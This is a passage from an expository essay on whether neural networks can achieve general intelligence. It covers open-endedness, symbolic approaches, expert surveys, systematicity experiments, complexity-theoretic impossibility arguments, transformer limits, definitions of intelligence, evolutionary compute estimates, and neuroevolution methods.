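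A television showing static defeats this measure, because every picture is new and none teaches anything. Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore proposed in 2024 that an open-ended system must produce things that an observer finds both novel and learnable. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting the item produced at time T after seeing everything up to time t. Their conditions are roughly these:

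- Novelty: however far ahead T is, some later item has a higher L(t, T). What the observer knows now is never enough for everything to come.
- Learnability: for a given T, L(t, T) falls as t increases. Seeing more of the history always helps.

Hughes and colleagues concluded that superhuman intelligence requires open-endedness. Television static is not open-ended, because watching it for an hour makes the next picture no easier to predict. A fixed collection of text isn't either, because an observer who learns it eventually finds nothing new in it. Sutton has a similar idea about babies, who drop a toy when they can learn nothing more from it, and he would reward an agent for its own learning progress.

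Stanley, Lehman and Clune have also criticised gradient descent. In a 2025 paper with Akarsh Kumar, they argued that it can train a network to produce the right outputs but leave its internal organisation tangled, which may make it harder to build on what the network has learned.

Momennejad and Raileanu, who are sympathetic to open-endedness, wrote in June 2026 that existing systems mostly learn to handle variations within one environment or one family of generated games. An agent can repeat a skill in a similar situation, but it rarely breaks the skill into parts it could use elsewhere. They propose training networks to predict the next "primitive", a basic operation such as comparing two things or retrieving a memory, so that the network learns a small set of operations and ways to combine them.

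Some material in their paper supports the other side. The paper cites work that found reusable primitives inside ordinary language models, so text prediction apparently produces some of them without a special objective. It also describes Voyager, a 2023 system in which a language model suggests its own next goals in a game world, writes a program for each new skill and combines old programs into new ones. Ordinary training gives the model a sense of what is worth trying, which novelty search lacks.

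But Voyager stores what it learns in a library of programs outside the network, and the network's weights don't change. So it is stronger evidence that an ordinary model can drive an open-ended search than that ordinary training is itself an open-ended search.

### Symbols and rules

Gary Marcus thinks that networks need symbols, as in algebra or a computer program, with rules that apply whatever the symbols stand for. Anyone who understands "copy this number" can copy a number they have never seen, but an old example of his shows how a network can fail to do so. A simple network is trained to copy four-digit binary numbers, but only on even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it will probably answer 1110. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it carries, and the last input was always 0 in training, so the weights carrying it never changed.

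That network does have this flaw, but not all networks do. A network that applies the same weights to every digit can learn to copy the last digit from practice on the other three. Marcus concludes more broadly that networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data, and he recommends neurosymbolic systems. These combine a network, which is good at recognising patterns, with an explicit program that stores facts and applies rules.

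The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Live Science, in *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, that conventional networks have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, and that gaps remain. He thinks this is why ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs.

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, tested how far symbols can go alone. Their program, AlexNot, uses no neural network and searches for short programs that explain the examples in a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual reasoning, for a small fraction of a cent each. Combined with the leading neural entry from the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they report is higher than either system scored alone. Large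 language models now do much better on this benchmark but use far more computing power. The experiment is therefore better evidence that symbols are cheap and useful than that networks need them.

Marcus sees the results of 2026 as support for his theory. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written the day OpenAI released the model, Marcus (2026) called it impressive and found it "vindicating" that the model wrote symbolic descriptions of the games it was playing. He said the key question was how robust this ability is. He did not accept the model's score as proof of AGI, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

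But Astra may support his opponents just as well. If it learned to write symbols during training, then symbols are as useful as Marcus says, but developers don't have to build them in. Similarly, people do algebra on paper with a brain made of neurons. However, Marcus notes that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so OpenAI may have added something that training alone would not have produced.

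Agüera y Arcas adds that language models can call on other programs to make up for their weaknesses. One side can call a network with a calculator a neurosymbolic system, while the other can call it a network that uses a tool. This disagreement is only about the name unless the network needs the tool for something that general intelligence requires.

### What surveys found

The most cited evidence of expert doubt comes from a survey for the 2025 AAAI report, in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Live Science reported this as doubt about large language models, but the question covered all current approaches, so respondents could have given the same answer whether they doubted language models or neural networks altogether.

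The survey had 475 participants. According to The Decoder, 67% were from academia and 53% were from North America, while van der Weij reports that 19% were from companies. Respondents chose which themes to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, for example, and 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, so the 76% may well describe a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI. When asked about embodied AI, 35% agreed that artificial evolution was a promising route to it.

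The respondents gave these opinions before the spring of 2025, and some of their reasons are now outdated. Live Science reported that some respondents cited benchmark scores that had levelled off and a rumoured GPT-5 that had never appeared. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The respondents may still be right about AGI, but we cannot assume they would answer the same way today.

Later studies have not repeated the question. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 experts and found that 46% expected only a few actors to be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens. CFR suggests that the split reflects disagreement about whether scaling will keep working, but this is an inference from answers about how many actors could develop such AI.

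According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), a 12-member panel for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI found in November 2026 that scaling was running short of good new data and that computing had become too expensive. The panel expected the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Panel member Peter Norvig had co-written the 2023 essay that declared AGI already here, so doubts about further scaling are compatible with the belief that ordinary training has already succeeded. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) credits scaling with AI's recent success but leaves open whether more of it will bring leaps in quality.

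### What would count against each view

| View | Missing ingredient | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Silver and Sutton | Continual learning from the agent's own actions, with rewards that depend on their consequences | A model that learned only from human data, and stopped learning on release, makes discoveries in several fields that experiments confirm |
| LeCun | A model of the physical world that predicts the results of actions | A model trained mainly on text handles unfamiliar objects as well as one trained to predict video and actions, after equal practice |
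| Stanley, Lehman, Clune and Hughes | Search that keeps finding new and learnable things without a fixed goal | Systems trained for fixed goals keep producing such things for years, while open-ended systems with equal computing power stall |
| Marcus | Explicit symbols and rules joined to the network | A network without outside programs or written notes learns new rules and applies them reliably to cases far from its examples |

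## The case that networks cannot, or that the question is confused

LeCun, Sutton and Marcus want to change how networks learn or what developers combine them with, and they expect the right combination to work. Other critics argue that no network trained on data could be generally intelligent, and some think the idea of general intelligence is too confused for the question to have an answer.

"Cannot" has several meanings here. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments by obstacle. Human-level language might be impossible for any computer, or possible but too slow to be practical. A computer might be able to produce it quickly but be unable to learn it from a feasible amount of data. Current types of language model might be unable to represent it, or language might not be a computation at all. Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly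 large number of the arguments are about learning, even when they seem to make a stronger claim. One of his examples is LeCun's demand for a world model. Universal approximation suggests that a large enough network could represent such a model, so the open question is whether a network can learn one from text.

### Recombining familiar parts

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because the two thoughts have the same parts in different places. A program that manipulates symbols by rules gets this ability automatically. They argued that a network only learns associations, so it could handle one sentence without being able to handle the other. They concluded that networks are poor models of the mind.

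They did allow that somebody might build a symbol system out of a network, but they argued that the symbols would then explain the intelligence and the network would be an implementation detail. That distinction matters to a psychologist, but we can decide whether a network can be intelligent just by knowing whether training can make one behave systematically.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned this into an experiment called SCAN. A network reads a command and must produce the matching actions. The right answer to "jump opposite left and walk thrice" is to turn left twice, jump, and walk three times. SCAN has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 possible commands. They tried 180 designs of recurrent networks, which read their input one word at a time.

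After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network design got 99.8% of the rest right. One design scored about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands. But the networks did much worse when the test commands differed systematically from the training commands. After training on every command that needed up to 22 actions, the best design got only 20.8% right on commands that needed 24 to 48. Its score rose to 60.2% when the experimenters gave it the correct number of actions, so some of its errors came from ending the sequence at the wrong point.

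Another test addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument more directly. The training data contained "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of phrase. The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". In Lake and Baroni's words, they "fail spectacularly" at this, although a child who knows "walk twice" would manage it.

The training data may partly explain the failure. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that the networks had memorised patterns that were in the data. "Jump" never appeared with another word, so a rule that it always stands alone fitted the examples as well as the intended rule did. People reject that rule because they already know how verbs behave, whereas these networks had been trained on only three other verbs of that kind. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues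 that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

Changing the network helped somewhat. A design that processed grammar separately from meaning did substantially better than other recurrent networks. Dessì and Baroni found that convolutional networks, which look at several neighbouring words at once, also did better. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), however, the convolutional networks' errors were not systematic, which suggests they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

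A change in training helped much more. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a standard transformer on a long series of small tasks, each with its own rules. The input contained some worked examples and a new instruction that combined their parts. Because the rules changed between tasks, the network had to work out what each word meant from the examples and could not rely on memorised meanings. Training on many tasks to get better at learning new ones is called meta-learning.

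Lake and Baroni then gave the network and 25 people the same test, with 14 examples in an invented language and 10 new instructions. People gave the exact answer the rules require 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. When the answer had to be longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The close match is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni had mixed human-style errors into the training at about the rate people make them. The most systematic of ten training runs provides better evidence, since it got everything right when the network gave its most probable answers. On SCAN, the method cut errors to below 1% in tests of new words and new combinations, including the "jump" test, but those tests did not cover new sentence structures.

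So a network with no added symbolic machinery can be systematic, and a supposed lack of systematicity is no longer a reason to think that networks can never be intelligent. But Lake and Baroni trained their network specifically for this skill. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar result. After meta-learning, a network could infer rules from a few examples and apply them to new combinations of colours and animals. Like people, it did better when examples of the same kind were grouped together than when they were mixed.

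Systems in everyday use can still fail in the way Fodor and Pylyshyn described. In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), the philosopher Raphaël Millière says that an image generator could draw a pelican riding a bicycle, but when asked for a bicycle riding a pelican, it kept drawing the pelican on top. A seven-year-old girl drew the second picture at once, although nobody had ever asked her for one. This anecdote about one system doesn't show how common such failures are, but it does show that success on SCAN-like tasks doesn't guarantee systematic behaviour everywhere.

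### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much broader claim. They say they have proved that no method, present or future, can feasibly learn human-like behaviour from data. If they are right, better training would not help, and neither would Marcus's symbols if a machine had to learn them from examples.

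They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many perfect examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with something that a person might do in it. She wants a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, written as a string of n bits.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s.
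- |B_s|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random.
- ε(n) is the required improvement on chance. It may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

This is a very low bar. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and an improvement of 1/n², the program needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method also does not have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of doing so is not negligible.

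The theorem states that this problem is nevertheless intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of n. If the time grew as 2^n, it would be about 10^30 when n is 100, compared with 10,000 for a tractable problem whose time grew as n².

The proof is by contradiction. It starts from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a solver gets random strings of bits, each with the label 0 or 1. The solver also gets a promise that one of two things is true: either some short, fast program gets every label right, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Telling which is true sounds easy, but Shuichi Hirahara's work in 2022 implies that it is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then reason as follows:

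1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for her problem.
2. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and let her method learn from them.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh strings. Repeat the whole process several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it does not, then very probably none does.
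5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system produced in the near future is at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but goes wrong in an exponentially large number of situations. They think rigorous tests will keep exposing the difference.

The weak point is step 2. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Guerzhoy objects that the proof allows any source of strings and labels that a fast program could generate, even one that looks nothing like human behaviour. But Dr. Ingenia only needs a method that works on human behaviour, which has a lot of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, for example, and natural images have regularities that random dots lack. Her method might succeed on such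 data and fail on Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the proof reaches no contradiction.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to a different task, deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A machine can easily learn this. Yet if we replace "human behaviour" with "image brightness" throughout the proof, every step works just as well, and we have "proved" that nobody can learn it.

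The appendix to the original paper requires the learning method to work for any source of examples. Guerzhoy says the proof can work with that requirement, but then it shows only that no fast method can learn everything. Computer scientists have known for decades that some easily computed functions are not learnable. Calling a particular logic puzzle hard because it belongs to a family that contains hard puzzles would be a similar mistake.

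Guerzhoy also considers that someone might repair the proof by assuming people can carry out any procedure, including a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards from the result. Some human behaviour would then be impossible to learn from inputs and outputs alone. However, people have limited working memory, so they would usually need to write down the intermediate steps with pen and paper, and a learner that sees those steps may have a much easier problem. If the training data included computer code for the procedure, the problem would probably be easy.

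A proof about real learners would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, seem to learn images easily because their design suits images. Nobody knows whether some design suits human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy claims that van Rooij and colleagues have not proved that learning human behaviour is infeasible, but does not claim to have proved that it is feasible.

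Ordinary language models provide some evidence that human text has a structure networks can learn. The text so far is a kind of situation, and the next token is a piece of human behaviour. A random guess from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is right 0.002% of the time, whereas the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies that a large model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations become more complex.

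The theorem also concerns human-like behaviour, which general intelligence may not require. A network trained by reward to prove theorems need not prove them as a person would. Van Rooij and colleagues mainly want to stop psychologists from treating AI systems as models of human thought. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar criticism, that AI has a history of confusing artefacts with theories of cognition, or even with minds. Even a very capable machine could be a bad theory of how people think.

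Guerzhoy's later paper raises a further difficulty for anyone who thinks that minds are physical. If no physical process could feasibly produce creatures with human language, our existence would be an exponentially unlikely accident. The only way to avoid that conclusion would be to reject P ≠ NP, the standard assumption that some problems are much harder to solve than their answers are to check. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem does not apply to evolution, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour. The theorem would then stand, but they would be admitting that minds can arise without such learning.

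### What a transformer cannot do in one pass

Some limits on transformers are proven. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at once. This makes it fast but limits how many operations it can do in sequence before producing an output.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with limited numerical precision that answers without writing out intermediate steps can compute only what a class of simple circuits called TC⁰ can compute. These circuits have a fixed number of layers however long the input is, and their gates count how many of their inputs are on. They can perform addition and multiplication and compute parity.

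Keeping track of a shuffle is probably outside the class. Suppose five cups start in the order ABCDE, and someone makes these swaps:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Places 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| Places 2 and 5 | BECDA |
| Places 1 and 3 | CEBDA |

Three swaps are easy to follow, but David Barrington showed in the 1980s that following an arbitrarily long shuffle of five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹. Most theorists believe that this class is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can work out the final order for arbitrarily long shuffles in a single pass.

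A deep transformer can still handle long shuffles. It can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into groups of four, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps, and twenty for about a million. So the theorem implies only that for every fixed number of layers, some shuffles are too long. It does not imply that a large model will fail on shuffles of practical length.

The limit also disappears if the model writes down the order after every swap, as in the table. Each new line depends only on the line before it and the next swap, so a small network can produce it, and the text serves as the network's memory. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that, under some technical assumptions, a transformer can solve every problem of this kind if it can write a number of steps proportional to the input length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length,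 it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Current reasoning models write out steps before they answer, so the theorem does not rule out general intelligence in them. People also use pen and paper for long calculations. But the model has to learn which steps to write, and a mistake in one line of the table spoils every later line. Learning can be much easier when the training covers the intermediate steps, as Kim and Suzuki found with parity.

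Critics sometimes apply the limits of simpler models to transformers. Guerzhoy thinks the phrase "stochastic parrots" suggests a comparison with n-gram models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of previous words. Such a model cannot add two arbitrarily long numbers, because it ignores digits outside its window. A transformer can attend to its whole input, so this argument does not apply to it.

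Sublime (2024) argues in *The AI Race* that deep neural networks are "poor candidates" for general intelligence, citing the many limitations of three families of modern AI. These limitations are a reason for doubt, but they cannot prove that all future networks will share them.

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that no computer of any kind could match the human mind. He relies on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose thinks mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their thinking must go beyond what a computer can do. Critics usually reply that the theorem applies only to consistent systems, and nobody has shown that human reasoning is consistent.

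### Is there one thing to measure?

LeCun has remarked that people are not general. If human intelligence is specialised, a machine could match it without being general, or be more general in some ways and still seem stupid to us. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) develops a similar idea into an argument against ranking minds on a single scale.

Like Legg and Hutter, Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence by the goals a system can achieve in different environments, but they reject any single weighting of those goals and environments. Every creature does well in some environments and badly in others. People cannot communicate with dolphins by echolocation or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they would do poorly by a dolphin's standards. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at spelling.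 Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore see no principled reason to make human strengths the standard.

A single score for general intelligence would require listing the types of task and deciding how much each counts. Suppose one system scores 95 in language and 35 in vision, while another scores 60 in both. With equal weights, the first system has the higher average, 65 to 60. If vision counts for 70%, the first system's average falls to 53 and the second's stays at 60. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that many such weightings are about equally plausible, so any exact score would be arbitrary.

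A single score leaves out less when abilities are closely correlated. If systems that are good at language were nearly always good at vision, most ways of weighting the abilities would give the same ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that the links between abilities are weak across species, and to some extent within them. They also point out that a high IQ test score may indicate wider ability in people but not in machines. This is an empirical claim, which researchers can check for networks by measuring how unevenly they perform.

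Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI can combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. They use this contrast to answer a common argument against neural networks. Researchers can change an image so slightly that people see no difference, yet a network that had recognised the object now gives it an absurd label. Marcus and others have taken this as a sign that the network's grasp of the object was superficial. But Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that networks respond consistently to real patterns in these images that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack general intelligence.

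They conclude that a bizarre failure on one task, or a small range of tasks, does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that success on one task does not show that a system has it. This seems right, but a defender of some system could use the same reasoning to excuse one failure after another. To prevent this, the defender has to say in advance which goals and environments the system should handle, so that enough failures among them would count against the claim that it is generally intelligent.

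People who think a rough concept is good enough, such as Chen and colleagues, can accept most of this. They need only some clear cases, and the example with two systems partly supports them. A third system that scored 50 in language and 30 in vision would rank below the other two under any weighting, because it is worse at everything. Physical fitness is similar. A coach may be unable to say whether a sprinter or a marathon runner is fitter, but can tell that both are fitter than someone who gets out of breath on the stairs.

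Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, also doubts that anyone will find a universal definition. He suggests describing intelligence by a list of features, such as learning, adaptability, planning, reasoning and the efficient use of resources, each of which comes in degrees. He thinks experts who disagree strongly about similar systems are often judging different features under the same name. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers today's language models intelligent, for example, while LeCun has said that AI systems are not even as smart as a house cat. But Nguyen warns that without a sufficiently clear account of intelligence, researchers will each measure progress in their own way and their results will not build on one another.

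A rough concept can therefore support comparisons, but only if a test covers enough of what the concept includes. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scienceline that none of the tests experts have proposed is satisfactory. She gave the example of a test in which a machine must go on the internet and work out how to make a million dollars, and called it misguided. A program that could only trade shares might pass it.

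## What evolution shows, in nature and in simulation

Human beings are evidence that blind trial and error can produce general intelligence. About 600 million years ago, the most advanced nervous systems belonged to tiny animals, perhaps similar to jellyfish. Copying, random mutation and selection led from animals like these to people, without foresight or the calculation of gradients. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it.

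### Did evolution get lucky?

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. The first is that a blind process produced intelligence, so the problem cannot be extremely hard and engineers will probably solve it too, by some method. The second is that engineers could produce intelligence by running evolution on a fast enough computer. Both assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. This is difficult to check, because everybody who wondered about it would live on a planet where intelligence had evolved, even if that happened on only one living planet in 10^1000.

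Whether our existence is evidence at all depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know these rules and see that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

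- Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random choice from the people who exist. A low room number is certain after heads and has a 1% chance after tails, so the odds are 100 to 1 for heads.
- The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more people exist. Tails produces 100 times as many people, so the odds start at 100 to 1 for tails. The low room number then cancels this out, and heads and tails are equally likely.

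Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does contains far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. The assumption also implies that anyone who thinks there is even a tiny chance that infinitely many observers like us exist must become certain that they do.

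Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence is no evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, so we need evidence that observers would not be bound to find, such as intelligence outside our own line of descent. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows evolved roughly the same abilities, and their line split from ours about 300 million years ago. Getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal is therefore probably not very hard. But nervous systems evolved only once, according to Shulman and Bostrom, and so did human-level intelligence. Either could have taken enormous luck. An octopus brain might also work in a way that evolution could never extend to human level, just as nobody can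 easily turn a chess program into a general problem-solver.

The date at which people appeared is another clue to how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Suppose human evolution required n hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than Earth can support life. The chance of completing all of them within a time t is then proportional to t^n. Earth may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion years out of a total of about 5.5 billion, so people appeared about 80% of the way through. Among similar planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share on which it appears this early is 0.8^n. That is 80% for one hard step, 21% for seven and about one in five billion for a hundred. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom think it very likely that at most one has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. However, this method limits only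 the number of hard steps, and even a single step could be so unlikely that it would take about a trillion planets for it to happen once.

Human evolution shows that a network of living neurons can be generally intelligent. It is weaker evidence that evolution can produce such a network without extraordinary luck, and it does not show how much computing power an engineer would need to do the same.

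### The cost of repeating evolution

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. (TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world economy profoundly.) The estimate multiplies three rough numbers:

| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the first neurons | 10^16 seconds | About 600 million years |
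| Animals alive at any moment | 10^21 | Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of small worms |
| Operations per second in each animal | 10^4 | One well-studied nematode has about 7,500 connections between its neurons |
| Total | 10^41 operations | |

Cotra based the estimate on worms because they are so numerous. Together they perform 10^25 operations (additions or multiplications) per second. The world's 7 billion people, at 10^15 operations per second each, perform slightly fewer, 7 × 10^24, and for nearly all of evolutionary history there were no people.

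*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), though a commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. On Cotra's estimate, evolution performed 10^41 operations, which is 10^15 times as many as 10^26. The same estimate implies that the world's nervous systems perform 10^26 operations in ten seconds.

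This comparison may overstate the computation needed to repeat evolution. Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and most of the animals in the estimate were worms. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection's power goes to things like the contest between parasites and immune systems, and that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. In a dangerous environment, an animal may also die before it benefits from a better ability to learn. Engineers could avoid much of this waste, for example by using smaller populations and testing directly for the abilities they want. Nobody knows how much computation that would save, but Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the reduction could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

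The computation required could also be higher than 10^41 operations. The estimate covers nervous systems but leaves out the bodies and surroundings that a simulation would have to include in some form. If evolution was lucky to produce intelligence, engineers might have to repeat the whole process many times. The computation needed to simulate even a single neuron is uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom considered neuron models ranging from crude summaries to detailed electrical simulations, and concluded that repeating evolution within a year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations over the year.

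The two numbers also measure different kinds of work. Evolution started without language, mathematics or science, while Claude learned from text by people who had all three. People also designed its network and training method. The 10^26 operations include none of that earlier work. The number of operations is also an unreliable guide to ability. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits better algorithms with much of the recent progress, according to the Chinese news outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

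We could instead compare training with one person's learning. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 in total. A model trained with 10^26 operations used a hundred times as many. Epoch AI notes in a discussion of Cotra's work that the question of how much computation trained the human brain has no single obvious interpretation.

The size of the human genome suggests that both evolution and lifetime learning matter. Cotra estimates that the genome holds 750 million bytes, or 6 billion bits, while a brain has at least 10^14 connections. That is about one bit for every 17,000 connections, so the genome cannot specify them one by one. Evolution must have produced a compact plan for a brain that then develops and learns. An engineer copying evolution's result would therefore need to find a good learner, but not the contents of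 an adult mind.

Cotra gave about 90% probability that 10^41 operations or fewer would be enough to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. The main forecast in Cotra's report, which combined several such estimates, centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* praises the report for recognising the importance of scaling, but considers that date no longer plausible.

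### Evolving the shape of a network

Researchers have been evolving artificial networks for decades at a tiny fraction of this cost. One of the best-known methods is NEAT, short for NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002. It evolves the connections of a network as well as their weights:

1. Start with many very simple networks, whose inputs connect directly to their outputs.
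2. Score each network on the task.
3. Group similar networks into species, and let each network compete mainly within its own species.
4. Let the better networks reproduce. Some offspring combine two parents, and others have one.
5. Mutate the offspring by changing weights, adding a connection or adding a unit. Then return to step 2.

Adding a unit could easily ruin a network that works, so NEAT puts the new unit in the middle of an existing connection. If A feeds B with a weight of 0.7, the new unit C receives A's signal with a weight of 1 and passes its output to B with a weight of 0.7. The network behaves almost as before, and later mutations can make C useful. The changed network also has time to improve, because it competes with similar networks in its species instead of with rivals that have had longer to improve.

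Combining two networks of different shapes is hard because different units may do the same job in each. NEAT gives every new connection a serial number, which all descendants inherit. When two networks reproduce, NEAT lines up the connections with matching numbers to identify the parts that have a common origin.

Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT on balancing two poles of different lengths on a simulated cart, without giving the network the speeds of the cart or poles. The network had to infer those speeds, which requires a form of memory. NEAT needed about 33,000 trials on average, compared with about 169,000 for the best earlier method in their comparison. However, the successful networks were small, and adding one connection at a time is a slow way to build a network with billions of connections.

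### Evolving all the weights at once

Evolution strategies, which move a network's weights by a score-weighted average of random changes, keep its structure fixed and mutate every weight together. Written out in full, the update is:

θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Z_n × ε_n, summed over the N copies

- θ is the list of the parent's weights.
- ε_n is the list of random numbers for copy n, whose weights are θ + σ × ε_n. The number σ sets the size of the mutations.
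- Z_n is the copy's score. It equals the copy's reward minus the average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.
- α is the learning rate.

Suppose a network has two weights, and only the first affects its reward. Four copies receive the changes (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) and (−1, −1), and earn rewards of 3, 3, 1 and 1. The average reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the standardized scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. For the first weight, the average of score times change is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1. For the second, it is (1 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0. The method therefore raises the first weight and leaves the second unchanged, with no prior information about which one affects the reward. In practice the changes are random, so changes to irrelevant weights do not cancel exactly. The remaining noise is the main reason to expect problems in large networks.

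The idea dates from the 1970s. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to deep networks that learned to play Atari video games and control simulated robots. They spread the copies over many processors, which only had to exchange scores. Each processor could recreate the others' mutations from the starting values of their random-number generators, so there was no need to send millions of weights. With 1,440 processor cores, a simulated human figure learned to walk in about ten minutes. On the games, the method did about as well as reinforcement learning but needed three to ten times as much play.

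Later experiments stayed at a few million weights, and the early ones often used populations of 10,000 or more. Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies to tune language models with billions of weights. They used a puzzle called Countdown, in which a model must reach a target number from a given set. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The model received a reward for its whole answer, with no guidance on individual steps. These were the percentages of correct answers for five of the seven models they tested:

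| Model and number of weights | Before tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

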